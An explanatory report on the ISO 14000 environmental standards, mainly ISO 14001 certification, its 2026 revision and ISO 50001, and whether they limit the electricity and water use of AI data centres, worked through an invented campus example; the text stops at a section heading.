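# The ISO 14000 environmental management standards and whether they constrain AI infrastructure

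## What the ISO 14000 standards are and how certification works

The ISO 14000 series is a set of voluntary international standards for managing and measuring organisations' effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies based in Geneva, publishes it. The best-known standard in the series, ISO 14001, sets requirements for an environmental management system, which means the policies, processes and records an organisation uses to manage those effects. It is also the one companies are certified to.

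Some holders of those certificates own AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, servers, chips, cooling and power supply that companies use to train and run AI models. These facilities use a great deal of electricity, and many also use a great deal of water. Whether certification limits any of that use depends largely on what an auditor checks and how much of a company the certificate covers.

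ISO's technical committee 207 (TC 207) has been responsible for the series since 1993. According to ISO, Canada's national standards body runs the committee's secretariat, and its British counterpart, BSI, runs the subcommittee for ISO 14001. Outside organisations can follow the work as liaison members, and ISO's published list includes both the Sierra Club and the World Steel Association. TC 207's remit excludes "setting limit values and levels of environmental performance", so no standard in the series caps the electricity or water that a data centre may use. A cap has to come from a law, a contract or the company's own targets. ISO also cannot make anyone adopt a standard, though a government or a customer can make adoption a condition of doing business.

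### The members of the series

ISO lists 74 published standards across the committee's six subcommittees. Of these, 19 concern life cycle assessment, 18 concern greenhouse gases and climate, and only 14 concern management systems. The table groups the standards that matter most for AI infrastructure by purpose.

| Standards | Function | What an outside body can issue |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001 | Requirements for an environmental management system | A management-system certificate |
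| ISO 14004 and the ISO 14002 series | Advice on building such a system and applying it to particular topics | Nothing; these are guidance |
| ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 | Life cycle assessment | A critical review of one study |
| ISO 14064 and ISO 14067 | Greenhouse gas accounts of an organisation or project; carbon footprint of a product | A verification statement on one set of figures |
| ISO 14046 | Water footprint | A critical review of one study |
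| ISO 14020 series | Environmental labels and declarations | For some types, a label or a verified declaration for one product |

Of these, only ISO 14001 can lead to a management-system certificate. ISO 14004 and the ISO 14002 series help organisations apply it, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/TC 207/SC 1/WG 11* describes one part of the ISO 14002 series as dealing with water. The remaining standards in the table prescribe how to do a calculation or make a claim. For example, a company can pay an outside verifier to check its emissions accounts against ISO 14064 and give an opinion on those accounts for that period. That opinion doesn't cover how the company runs its sites, and an ISO 14001 certificate isn't evidence that anyone has calculated a product's footprint.

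Two terms are central to ISO 14001. An environmental aspect is an element of an organisation's activities, products or services that interacts with the environment. A data centre's aspects include its electricity use and the exhaust from its backup generators. Compliance obligations are the laws an organisation must obey and the other requirements it must or chooses to meet. ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), the current text of ISO 14001, defines them broadly enough to include an agreement with a community group.

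In the measuring standards, life cycle assessment is a method for adding up environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. The analyst reports the results per functional unit, a stated quantity of service. For an AI model, this might be one training run or 1,000 answers. A result per training run leaves out the impacts of using the model after training. Analysts of computing equipment also distinguish between operational emissions, which come from running the equipment, and embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting and disposing of it.

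Companies usually divide their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. These terms come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which is separate from the ISO standards, and ISO 14064 uses somewhat different categories. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, such as those from its diesel generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, which for an AI company include those from manufacturing its chips. Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity, while the market-based method uses the emissions rates of the company's power contracts and certificates. A company with a data centre on a coal-heavy grid and enough wind-power certificates can therefore report large Scope 2 emissions by the location-based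 method and close to none by the market-based method for the same electricity.

Data-centre operators also cite ISO 50001 and power usage effectiveness (PUE), neither of which is part of the ISO 14000 series. ISO 50001 is ISO's standard for energy management systems, and companies can be certified to it much as they are to ISO 14001. PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so the minimum is 1.0. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, power conversion and the rest of the building use 20 units of energy for every 100 that reach the computing equipment. A low PUE means that this overhead is small relative to the energy used for computing, however much energy the data centre uses in total.

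### From BS 7750 to the 2026 edition

ISO 14001 has a British forerunner, BS 7750, a standard for environmental management systems that BSI published in 1992. In June of that year, governments at the United Nations "Earth Summit" in Rio de Janeiro adopted Agenda 21, a programme that, among other things, urged businesses to treat environmental management as a priority. ISO set up TC 207 in 1993 and published the first edition of ISO 14001 in 1996.

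The second edition of ISO 14001 followed in 2004 and the third in September 2015. The third gave top management a larger role and introduced life-cycle thinking, according to *ISO 14001:2026* by ANSI, the American standards body. ISO published the fourth edition on 15 April 2026. UKAS (2026), which accredits certifiers in Britain, calls the changes "mostly minor" compared with earlier revisions.

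UKAS set 30 October 2026 as the earliest date on which it would approve certifiers to issue accredited certificates to the 2026 edition of ISO 14001, and has given them until 30 April 2029 to move all their customers to it. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Transition Requirements for ISO 14001:2026* (2026) sets the same final date. Until then, a valid certificate may still refer to the 2015 edition, and at the end of 2026 most presumably do.

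### How a company comes to hold a certificate

A company that wants to show that it conforms to ISO 14001 has four ways of doing so, which ISO sets out in the introduction to the standard:

- It can assess itself and declare that it conforms.
- It can ask parties with an interest in it, such as customers, to confirm that it conforms.
- It can ask an outside party to confirm its self-declaration.
- It can seek certification of its management system by an external organisation.

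ISO does not rank these, and it accepts a claim of conformity only from an organisation that meets all of the requirements. But a self-declaration involves no outside check, so a company's statement that it "conforms to ISO 14001" may rest only on its own judgement. A reader who wants outside confirmation has to ask for the certificate.

Outside firms called certification bodies audit an organisation's management system and issue the certificate. ISO issues none itself (ISO, 2017). Accreditation bodies oversee the certification bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, DAkkS in Germany and ANAB in the United States. The accreditation bodies recognise one another through an international association, which until the end of 2025 was the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories,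 according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. ISO writes the rules for certification bodies (ISO/IEC 17021-1) and accreditation bodies (ISO/IEC 17011), but controls neither group.

Accreditation is optional too. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 14001* describes it as a step certification bodies can take to give more confidence in their services. A firm that no accreditation body has examined can still sell ISO 14001 certificates, so an accreditation body's mark is worth looking for.

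The process starts with the certificate's scope, which is the list of sites and activities it will name. Auditors examine only what is in the scope. Bureau Veritas (2026), a large certification body, tells its customers that the next steps are an optional trial audit, a "stage 1" audit and a "stage 2" audit. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they check whether the system operates as the documents describe. They work by sampling, so they read some of the records, interview some of the staff and, where a company has many similar sites, may visit only some of them. A single certificate can cover sites in several countries. For example, the directory kept by BSI, which is both a standards body and a certification body, lists an ISO 14001 certificate for the IT services company Atos that includes sites in Bezons, Échirolles,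 Düsseldorf and Berlin belonging to several legal entities.

A certificate normally runs for three years. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires at least one audit in every calendar year of that cycle, as European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, has confirmed. The audits between certifications are called surveillance audits, and a fuller recertification audit comes before renewal. In March 2026 European Accreditation found that certifiers had broken the rules by issuing one-year certificates instead, which they did partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit. Accreditation exists in part to guard against the conflict of interest that arises because companies pay their own auditors.

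Outsiders see little of what an audit produces beyond the certificate, which names the client, the sites and the activities covered at each. The audit report is confidential, and DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* stresses that a certification body may not share information about a client without the client's written consent. The IAF has tried to make certificates searchable in a global database. Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, reported that 2,335 certification bodies were uploading to it under a rule in force since October 2024. The total of 2.55 million certifications covers every kind of management system. However, DAkkS does not enforce the rule in Germany and warns certifiers there that uploading may be unlawful. A company's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that it holds no certificate.

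The IAF and ISO explained what a certificate establishes in a 2009 joint statement, which they have since replaced with a general one for all management systems. An accredited certificate gives confidence that, within its scope, the organisation has identified its environmental aspects, set objectives and put controls in place, and that it checks its own compliance with the law. It does not show that the organisation is "currently achieving optimal environmental performance", and the audit behind it is not a full check of legal compliance. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), from ISO's conformity assessment committee, CASCO, adds that certification applies to the management system, not to the organisation or its products. A "certified data centre" is therefore, strictly, a data centre with a certified management system.

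### How many certificates there are

ISO estimates the number of certificates through a yearly survey of certification bodies. According to ISO's notes to the 2022 survey, a certificate counts if an accredited certifier issued it in the survey year or the two years before and it is still valid on 31 December. A site is a permanent location where an organisation carries out work or a service. For 2024, the latest year available, *ISO Survey 2024*, an infographic by the certification company GlobalSTD, reports 676,232 ISO 14001 certificates covering 1,176,389 sites. ISO's announcement of the 2026 edition of ISO 14001, carried by Quality Digest, gives a consistent figure of "more than 670,000 certified organizations", although that wording is a little loose because one organisation can hold several certificates. ISO 50001 is a much smaller scheme, with 38,482 certificates.

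The trend in ISO 14001 certificates is harder to interpret than the total because the survey has changed over time. Umweltbundesamt's *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025), a chart by Germany's federal environment agency, shows certificates rising from 1,491 in 1996 to 362,610 in 2017. ISO then changed its survey method, and the count for 2018 fell to 307,059. The agency warns against comparing figures from before and after the change. China's accreditation body did not take part in the 2023 survey, which disrupted the series again.

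| Year | ISO 14001 certificates | What affects the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 362,610 | Last year of the old method |
| 2018 | 307,059 | New method |
| 2022 | 528,903 | China included |
| 2023 | 300,410 | China's accreditation body absent |
| 2024 | 676,232 | China included, with 381,019 |

GlobalSTD reports growth of 125% from 2023 to 2024, but nearly all of this is an artefact of China's inclusion in the 2024 figure. Without China, that figure is 295,213, slightly below the 2023 total. This doesn't show that certification elsewhere is shrinking, because different certifiers respond each year and the 2023 total may include some Chinese companies with foreign-accredited certificates. Italy, which has a separate official count, had 41,167 certified sites at the end of 2025, up from 37,540 a year earlier, according to Nisi and Nizzero's *Number of UNI-EN-ISO 14001 Certificates*. The same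 counting problem explains why a Standards Norway factsheet issued shortly before the 2026 edition gives a figure of "more than 300 000 organizations", less than half the number in ISO's announcement.

The share of certificates held by information technology companies cannbe calculated from these figures. GlobalSTD lists the five sectors with the most ISO 14001 certificates, which include metal products and construction but not information technology. The fifth sector has 5,757 certificates, so the recorded number for information technology should be lower. But most certificates must have no sector on record. The five leading sectors have 36,368 certificates, about 5% of the total, and even if each of the other 34 sectors in ISO's classification matched the fifth, the sum would reach only about a third of the total. Some data-centre operators may also be classified under real estate or communications.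 The country figures are more reliable. The United States, home of most of the largest AI companies, has 5,343 certificates, or 0.8% of the world total.

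## What ISO 14001 requires of a company that runs data centres

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO 14001 contain its requirements. Most of them require a company to decide something, act on the decision and keep evidence, which an auditor then checks against the decision. Most certificates are still governed by the 2015 wording. The European Union (2023) reprints that wording in full in the regulation for EMAS, its voluntary environmental management scheme, and adds requirements that show where ISO 14001 is less demanding.

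The 2015 edition of ISO 14001 explains that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Annex A gives guidance on interpreting the requirements but adds no new ones. Several safeguards that a reader might expect to be compulsory appear only in that annex.

An invented example shows what the clauses mean in practice. The owner of an AI campus wants an ISO 14001 certificate for it. The computing equipment draws 100 MW around the clock. With a PUE of 1.2, the whole site draws 120 MW and uses about 1,050 GWh of electricity a year (100 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours), of which the computing equipment takes 876 GWh and the overhead about 175 GWh. The campus buys its power from the grid, evaporates water for cooling and keeps gas-fired generators for outages.

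### Context, scope and leadership (clauses 4 and 5)

Clause 4 first requires the company to identify the internal and external issues that affect its environmental management system, including environmental conditions that the company affects or that could affect the company. For the campus, these might include drought in the river basin that supplies its cooling water and hot summers that make its chillers work harder.

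The company must also identify interested parties, such as neighbours, customers and the water utility, and decide which of their expectations it will adopt as compliance obligations. If the neighbours want less noise at night and no law requires it, the company may refuse. If it signs a noise agreement with them, the agreed limit becomes a compliance obligation and an auditor can ask for the noise readings.

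The 2015 edition does not require a written record of either exercise, though an auditor would question managers about both and most companies presumably keep a list. The first document it does require is the scope statement, which the company must make available to interested parties. The company chooses the scope, and the system must cover everything within it. If a separate power company owned the generators and ran them on the plot next door, the campus could leave them out of its scope, and their exhaust would then count, at most, as something the campus can influence. Annex A advises against using the scope to exclude facilities with significant environmental aspects, but its wording ("should") makes this a recommendation, not a requirement.

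Clause 5 makes top management accountable for the system's effectiveness and requires it to provide resources, assign responsibilities and build environmental requirements into ordinary business processes. When the scope covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part, which for the campus could be the site director. The executives who decide how much computing the company builds, and so how much electricity it needs, may then be outside the system.

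An auditor would interview the managers and might ask for budgets or minutes. The only document clause 5 requires is an environmental policy, which must be available to interested parties. The policy must commit the company to protecting the environment, fulfilling its compliance obligations and continually improving the management system "to enhance environmental performance". This last commitment is to improve the system, whereas EMAS also requires a separate commitment to continually improve environmental performance itself.

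### Aspects and obligations (clause 6)

The company must next list the environmental aspects of the campus that it can control or influence, along with their impacts. The list must take account of planned developments, abnormal conditions and foreseeable emergencies. The company then uses its own criteria to decide which aspects are significant, and the rest of the system deals mainly with those.

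ISO does not prescribe a scoring method. One simple approach is to rate each aspect from 1 to 5 for scale, severity and frequency, then multiply the three ratings. In the example, where both the campus and the scores are invented, the company treats any score of 40 or more out of 125 as significant.

| Aspect | Main impact | Scale × severity × frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Emissions from power stations | 5 × 4 × 5 | 100 |
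| Cooling water | Less water for other users in a dry basin | 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 |
| Purchased chips | Mining, chemicals and energy use in manufacturing | 4 × 4 × 3 | 48 |
| Noise from fans and chillers | Disturbance to neighbours | 2 × 3 × 5 | 30 |
| Discarded servers | Hazardous waste and lost materials | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| Backup gas generators | Nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide | 3 × 4 × 2 | 24 |
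| Refrigerants | Leaks of potent greenhouse gases | 2 × 4 × 2 | 16 |

Electricity, water and chips are significant under this scoring. Raising the threshold to 50 would remove chips from the list, while lowering it to 25 would add noise and discarded servers. The scores also depend on how the site runs. If the campus used gas turbines as its main power supply, as some AI sites do, the turbines' marks for scale and frequency would rise to 5 and their total score to 100.

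Annex A sets some limits on this freedom. The method should give consistent results, and the criteria should at least include environmental ones. A company can also consider legal requirements or public concern, so a run of complaints could make noise significant despite its score of 30. ISO does not intend companies to use these extra criteria to downgrade an aspect with a significant environmental impact. ISO 14001 requires the company to document its criteria but not to publish them. EMAS goes further and requires criteria that are reproducible, open to independent checking and public.

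Chip manufacturing is the environmental aspect that a company can most easily omit. The company must consider "a life cycle perspective", but according to Annex A this requires only careful thought about the stages it can control or influence, not a detailed life cycle assessment. The company itself determines how far its influence extends. If it buys tens of thousands of chips for a campus from one dominant supplier, it could conclude that it cannot influence how the factories run, and leave chip manufacturing off its list of aspects. An auditor could question that reasoning, especially if the company is one of the supplier's largest customers, but would find little in the text to support a formal objection. Under EMAS, by contrast, a list limited to the site and its facilities is insufficient.

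For this part of clause 6, an auditor would ask for the list of environmental aspects and impacts, the criteria for deciding which aspects are significant, and the resulting list of significant aspects.

The company also needs a record of its compliance obligations. For the campus, these would probably include an air permit that limits the generators' running hours, a permit to discharge cooling water, rules on refrigerants and electronic waste, and any environmental terms in its contracts. The company must have access to each obligation and know how it applies to the site. An auditor might pick the air permit, find its entry in the record, and ask who tracks the running hours and where the readings are kept.

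The company must also record the risks and opportunities it needs to address, although ISO does not require a formal risk-management method. It then plans how to address them, along with its significant aspects and its obligations. When planning, it must consider its technological options and its "financial, operational and business requirements". The campus could consider dry cooling, which uses less water but usually more electricity, and reject it as too expensive. Annex A recommends considering the best available techniques only where they are economically viable, cost-effective and "judged appropriate".

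### Two objectives that could both conform

Clause 6 also requires the company to set environmental objectives that are consistent with its policy and, "if practicable", measurable. The company must monitor and communicate these objectives, and update them as appropriate. For each one, it must decide what it will do, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will finish and how it will evaluate the results.

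The campus could set a strict objective to use no more than 1,000 GWh of electricity a year from 2029, however much computing it does. At the present computing load, PUE would have to fall from 1.2 to about 1.14. The objective would also limit growth, because even at the minimum PUE of 1.0 the site could run only about 114 MW of computing.

The company could instead set a weak objective, such as reducing PUE from 1.20 to 1.19 by the end of 2029. At the present load, this would save about 9 GWh a year, less than 1% of the campus's total electricity use. If the computing load grew to 150 MW, the campus would use about 1,564 GWh a year, nearly 50% more than today, and still meet the objective.

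Both objectives concern a significant environmental aspect, are measurable and have a target date. Either could satisfy clause 6 if it had a responsible manager, a budget and regular readings. An auditor would ask for the written objective, the plan and evidence of progress, but would have no basis in the standard for insisting on the first objective over the second.

The company could also do less than this and set no objectives for chips or water at the campus. Annex A gives significant aspects high priority when a company sets objectives, but the company does not need an objective for each one. ISO 14001 also has no equivalent of the EMAS rule that the means of achieving an objective cannot itself be the objective. "Complete a study of water recycling by 2028" could therefore pass, even if the campus never recycled any water.

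### Running the site (clauses 7 and 8)

Clause 7 requires anyone whose work affects the site's environmental performance to be competent, including contractors under the company's control. An auditor might ask for the training records of the technician who services the chillers. Staff must also know the environmental policy, the significant environmental aspects of their work and what happens if they do not follow the system's requirements.

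The company must decide what it will communicate about the environment, when, how and to whom. What it communicates must be reliable and consistent with the information in its management system, which gives an auditor a reason to compare a public claim about the campus's PUE with the meter readings. But ISO 14001 does not require the company to publish its PUE or its 1,050 GWh of energy use. Outsiders are entitled to see the policy and the scope statement. Beyond those, the company has to publish only what its own communication process and compliance obligations require. An EMAS participant must publish an environmental statement that an outside verifier has validated, and the statement normally includes total annual energy and water use.

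Clause 8, on daily operation, requires the company to set operating criteria for the processes that matter and to keep those processes within them. For the campus, these might be a temperature range for the server halls, a limit on the water each cooling tower uses, a schedule of refrigerant leak checks and a maximum number of hours for generator tests. The company must keep enough records to be confident that the work went as planned, so an auditor would check the operating logs for readings outside the limits. The company chooses the limits, except where a permit or another obligation fixes them.

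The 2015 edition also requires the company to control or influence outsourced processes, such as a contractor's maintenance of the cooling plant, but the company defines how much. When it buys products and services, it must determine its environmental requirements "as appropriate" and communicate the relevant ones to suppliers. The company might require its recycler to account for every discarded server, and an auditor could then ask for the contract and the recycler's certificates. The company might also ask its chip supplier for manufacturing emissions data, or it might decide that no such requirement is appropriate.

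Clause 8 also covers emergency preparedness. The campus could face a battery fire, a large refrigerant leak or a grid failure that keeps its generators running for days. The company has to plan its response to such events, train the people involved, test the plans periodically where practicable and revise them after a test or a real emergency. An auditor would ask for the plans and the reports from the last drills. The plans should address long generator runs because the exhaust from generating the 120 MW the campus needs could affect local air quality.

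### Checking and correcting (clauses 9 and 10)

Clause 9 requires the company to monitor, measure and evaluate its environmental performance. The company chooses what to measure, which methods to use and the criteria for evaluating the results, but it must use calibrated or verified equipment. To calculate PUE, the campus needs meters both where power enters the site and where it reaches the computing equipment. An auditor would ask for the readings, the calibration certificates and evidence that someone had analysed the results.

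The company must also periodically evaluate whether it is meeting its compliance obligations, and keep the results. If the evaluation finds that the campus ran its generators for 60 hours in a year when its permit allowed 50, the company must act on the breach. But according to Annex A, a breach that the system finds and corrects is not necessarily a "nonconformity", the term for a failure to meet a requirement of the standard or of the company's own system. The campus can therefore break a permit limit and keep its certificate, although the regulator may still penalise it. EMAS, by contrast, requires participants to provide evidence that they comply with environmental law.

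Internal audits check whether the system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and whether staff follow it. The company plans these audits around the environmental importance of each process and the results of earlier audits. Its auditors must be objective and impartial, and Annex A recommends that they not audit their own work where possible. The outside auditor would ask for the audit programme, the reports and evidence that managers received them.

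Top management then reviews the whole system at planned intervals. The review must consider matters including progress on objectives, trends in the measurements, compliance, complaints and whether resources are adequate. It must produce conclusions and decisions, which the company records. According to Annex A, the review can be part of an ordinary board meeting and need not go into detail. For the campus, the most informative record would be minutes showing what managers decided when electricity or water use rose faster than planned.

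If the 60 hours of generator use did amount to a nonconformity, Clause 10 would require the company to deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. The company might find that a contractor had repeated a series of tests because nobody had logged the first series. Shutting the generators down would correct the immediate problem, while a shared test log would be the corrective action, because it removes the cause. The company would then have to check that the log works. An auditor would ask for the record of the problem, the action and the result.

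Clause 10 also requires continual improvement, but Annex A leaves its "rate, extent and timescale" to the company. Under the 2015 edition's definition, improvement need not happen in all areas at once or without interruption. The campus could spend a year improving how it handles waste while its PUE stayed at 1.2.

### What the company decides for itself

ISO 14001 contains no "specific environmental performance criteria", and the 2026 edition keeps that statement unchanged from 2015. The standard also states that two organisations with similar activities but different technologies and performance goals can both conform. For example, suppose two campuses each have a 100 MW computing load, but one has a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total energy use divided by computing energy use) of 1.2 and the other 1.5. The first would use about 1,051 GWh a year and the second 1,314 GWh. Both could be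 certified, and their certificates would not show the difference.

An auditor could still raise a nonconformity if the campus left electricity off its list of environmental aspects, had no working meters, ignored its water permit or breached its own operating limits. A company that knows little about its own site would probably learn a good deal from meeting these requirements.

But the company can change the limits and objectives it sets for itself. If the campus had adopted the 1,000 GWh limit and then wanted to add another 50 MW of computing, its managers could replace the limit with the PUE objective. They would have to update their records and plan the expansion, and an auditor could ask whether the new objective still fitted the policy. If they kept the limit and missed it, they would have to decide on actions "if needed" in the management review. The company would not lose its certificate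 just for taking either course. Unless the limit also appeared in a permit or a contract, it would bind the company only for as long as management chose to keep it.

### What changed in 2026

The fourth edition keeps this structure. DNV, a large certification body, lists the main changes, and five of them bear on the campus.

- **Environmental conditions (clauses 4.1 and 4.2).** A 2024 amendment had already added climate change to the issues that a company considers. The new edition adds pollution levels, biological diversity and the use of natural resources. NSF, another certifier, explains that not every condition has to apply to every organisation, but that it expects companies to document their decisions. The campus would find it harder to pass over local water supplies in silence.
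- **Life cycle perspective (clause 6.1.2).** A new note explains the idea and is meant to strengthen it. Notes in ISO standards help readers to understand a requirement and do not create one, so the campus still does not have to calculate the footprint of its chips.
- **Planning of changes (clause 6.3).** This new clause calls for a structured approach to changes that affect the management system. If the campus were to double its computing load, the company would need to plan how its aspects, permits and controls would change. The clause does not require it to build less.
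- **External providers (clause 8.1).** "Outsourced processes" become "externally provided processes, products and services". This brings purchased chips and electricity more clearly under operational control.
- **Guidance (Annex A).** ISO has substantially revised its explanations of clauses 4 to 10.

ISO has also moved the text on risks and opportunities to a new clause, 6.1.4. According to LRQA's guide to the draft, *ISO 14001:2026 – What's Changing And What You Need To Do* (2025), companies must define objectives for each internal audit as well as its scope and criteria.

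Accounts differ on how much the revision changes, and ISO's own have been inconsistent. In a 2025 brochure, before the revised standard was published, ISO said that "no new requirements have been added", and ANSI has repeated the claim. In an article on the published edition, ISO calls the revision "a step change" in how environmental management supports business performance, though "not a reset", and describes performance rather than process as the defining measure. The certification body DNV considers the changes "quite moderate" and less extensive than those of 2015. ERM CVS, another certification body, wrote of the final draft that the changes "are not incremental". BSI quotes Paul Reeves, a member of its committee, who calls them "significant and helpful, rather than revolutionary".

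LRQA calls clause 6.3 "a new and auditable requirement", while NSF describes it as a requirement that ISO previously placed under environmental aspects and has now promoted to its own clause. The 2015 text largely supports NSF, since it already required companies to consider planned developments when listing their aspects and to control planned changes in their operations. The separate clause is new, and because auditors can cite it, they may well ask closer questions about expansion plans.

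DNV's description fits the text better than "step change" does. The foreword to the new edition lists the main changes as adopting ISO's latest common text for management systems and clarifying existing requirements. In ISO's (2026) marked-up version, most of the edits to the introduction, scope and definitions are to wording, such as replacing "fulfil" with "meet". One new note makes explicit that when a system covers part of a larger entity, "organization" means only that part. UKAS expects to need as little as 1.75 days to assess whether a certifier is ready for the new edition, citing the "limited nature of changes". The standard also contains no performance criteria, which it presumably would if performance had become the defining measure.

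The revision could still matter, depending on how auditors apply it. SLR Consulting's *Long awaited changes to the ISO 14001 standard for environmental management systems* argues that, for companies with net-zero pledges, the management system now directly helps provide evidence for those pledges. Several large data-centre operators have made such pledges. It is not yet clear whether auditors will press them for this evidence, because accredited certification to the new edition is so recent. British certifiers must stop issuing new certificates to the 2015 edition after 31 October 2027, and existing ones lapse in May 2029.

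### How ISO 50001 differs on energy

ISO 14001 has no requirements specific to energy management, but ISO 50001, whose current edition dates from 2018, requires a company to review its energy use, identify the uses that matter most, set a baseline and choose indicators to measure progress against it. The company must then demonstrate continual improvement in its energy performance, not just in its procedures.

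| | ISO 14001 | ISO 50001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All environmental aspects in the scope, including water, noise and waste | Energy |
| Energy data | The company decides what to measure | The company must have a baseline, indicators and a plan for collecting data |
| Improvement | The system must improve; the company chooses where and how fast | The company must demonstrate better energy performance |
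| Required level of performance | None | None |
| Buying servers | Environmental requirements "as appropriate" | Criteria for energy performance over the servers' working life, if they will affect the site's energy performance significantly |

If the campus improved only its waste handling in a given year, that could therefore count as improvement under ISO 14001 but not under ISO 50001. However, ISO 50001 does not specify how large the improvement must be, and the improvement can be in either energy efficiency or energy consumption. The weak objective, cutting PUE from 1.20 to 1.19, could qualify.

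It could qualify even if the campus grew. ISO 50001 requires the company to adjust its comparison for any factor, such as computing load, that significantly affects energy performance. With 150 MW of computing, the campus would use about 1,577 GWh a year at the old PUE of 1.2 and about 1,564 GWh at a PUE of 1.19. The company could report a saving of 13 GWh against the adjusted baseline, although its electricity use had risen by more than 500 GWh.

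ISO 50001 also has a narrower definition of improvement. If the campus replaced power from gas turbines with the same amount of wind power, its emissions would fall, but its servers and chillers would be no more efficient. The company would record that switch in its ISO 14001 system as a change to one of its significant aspects.

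## Five views on whether the standards constrain AI infrastructure

ISO 14001 would not stop the invented campus from using 50% more electricity, and few of the standard's defenders would say that it should. People disagree about whether the ISO 14000 standards change companies' practices in other ways, and whether those changes are enough for an industry growing this fast. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "constrain". Campaigners for legal limits use it to mean setting a ceiling. ISO and the certification bodies mostly use it to mean that a company does less damage than it would have without the standard, which could happen without any ceiling.

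Most positions on the question fall into five groups. They overlap, and some of the people and organisations below would accept parts of several.

### Management discipline works

In January 2012 Google announced that all the data centres it owned and ran in the United States were certified to ISO 14001 and a workplace safety standard. Kava (2012), the senior director in charge of them, summed up both standards in *Keeping our environmental management and workplace safety standards high* as "Say what you're going to do, then do what you say", followed by further improvement. Google had set its own goals and asked auditors to confirm that it had followed through. It cut its backup generators' oil consumption by 67% by running them less and working with manufacturers to lengthen the time between oil changes. It also devised a system to handle and recycle the battery in every server.

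Defenders of this view argue that a company that has never listed its impacts will overlook some of them, including some that are cheap to fix. A written objective with a date and a manager's name lets colleagues notice failure, and yearly audits make the objective awkward to drop. Defenders answer the complaint that companies choose their own goals by saying that ISO wrote the standard for every kind of organisation, and that no single limit on water use could suit both a hospital and a data centre. Kava treats this freedom as part of the design, saying that the standards list the key elements and that how to achieve them is "up to us".

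Operators and certifiers still describe the standard this way. Datacenter United, a data-centre operator, calls ISO 14001 "a continuous commitment to measurement, improvement and accountability". BSI's *What small businesses can do about the environmental impact* recommends the standard as assurance that sustainability "is embedded into everyday processes". ISO says the 2026 edition emphasises environmental performance because regulators, investors and customers now want proof of it, so performance affects which companies win business. ISO's Secretary-General, Sergio Mujica, says in ESG News' *ISO Sets New Global Standard for Environmental Performance* that the new edition helps organisations "achieve tangible results and demonstrate real impact".

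Some advocates overstate what ISO 14001 requires. Schellman's *Why Data Centers Need ISO 14001 Certification* (2024), published when the firm was preparing to offer accredited certificates, tells operators that the standard "mandates the implementation of practices to minimize resource consumption", such as water-efficient cooling, but no clause does so. The joint statement by IAF and ISO is more careful. It treats improvement as the purpose of the management system, which a certified organisation is expected to keep enhancing "in order to achieve improvements in its overall environmental performance".

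If this view is right, a company should do better after certification than a similar company without a certificate, probably most of all on impacts that nobody was watching before. Data-centre operators already have reason to manage electricity because it is a major running cost, whereas a list of environmental aspects can bring to light things like generator oil and spent batteries. FictionTalk's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026) reports that ISO cites a Standards Council of Canada study linking certificates to lower emissions per unit of GDP across countries. The view would be in doubt if certified companies were already cleaner before certification and improved no faster afterwards, because certification would then be identifying good managers rather than improving them.

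### A certificate attests procedure and can be for show

Management scholars have doubted the standard's effects for about two decades. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that adopting the standard tended to lead to "ceremonial behaviour intended to superficially show" that they conformed. In the paper's subtitle, Boiral asks whether ISO 14001 is a "rational myth", sociologists' term for a practice that organisations adopt because it seems rational, whether or not it works for them.

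Nobody seriously disputes that certification attests the procedures of a management system. IAF and ISO state that a certificate does not necessarily mean the organisation can prevent environmental accidents. Boiral makes the more contentious claim that, because auditors check procedure, a company that needs a certificate to satisfy a customer has every reason to perfect its procedures and leave the rest of the business unchanged. Other scholars call this decoupling. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* describes firms that adopt the standard "in a symbolic way that is decoupled from business practices", and offers this as the reason certified firms do not always perform better.

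At the invented campus, decoupling might mean that the site has an excellent list of aspects, well-trained technicians and calibrated meters, but the executives who decide how many chips to install never read any of its records. Practitioners make the criticism more bluntly. Trellis' *Is ISO 14001 Certification Still Relevant?* reports a "widespread perception that it simply provides cover for polluters".

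Boiral's position is milder than that. In a 2015 summary of a research project he led, Université Laval acknowledged that most empirical studies had found positive effects, while others had raised doubts. The claim to test is therefore that an outsider can learn little from a certificate alone. If this is right, results should vary widely among certified companies, depending on why they sought a certificate and how much staff use the system between audits. A company that certified only because a customer insisted should improve less than one whose managers wanted the system themselves. Evidence that certified companies generally improve, including reluctant ones, would count heavily against the sceptics.

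The 2026 edition offers another test of the two camps' views. DNV's *ISO 14001 revision* says the drafters set out to "limit the introduction of new requirements", so a sceptic would expect companies to update their documents and carry on much as before. If ISO is right about the shift towards results, measured performance at certified sites should start to improve faster as they move to the new edition.

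### The measuring standards are the useful part

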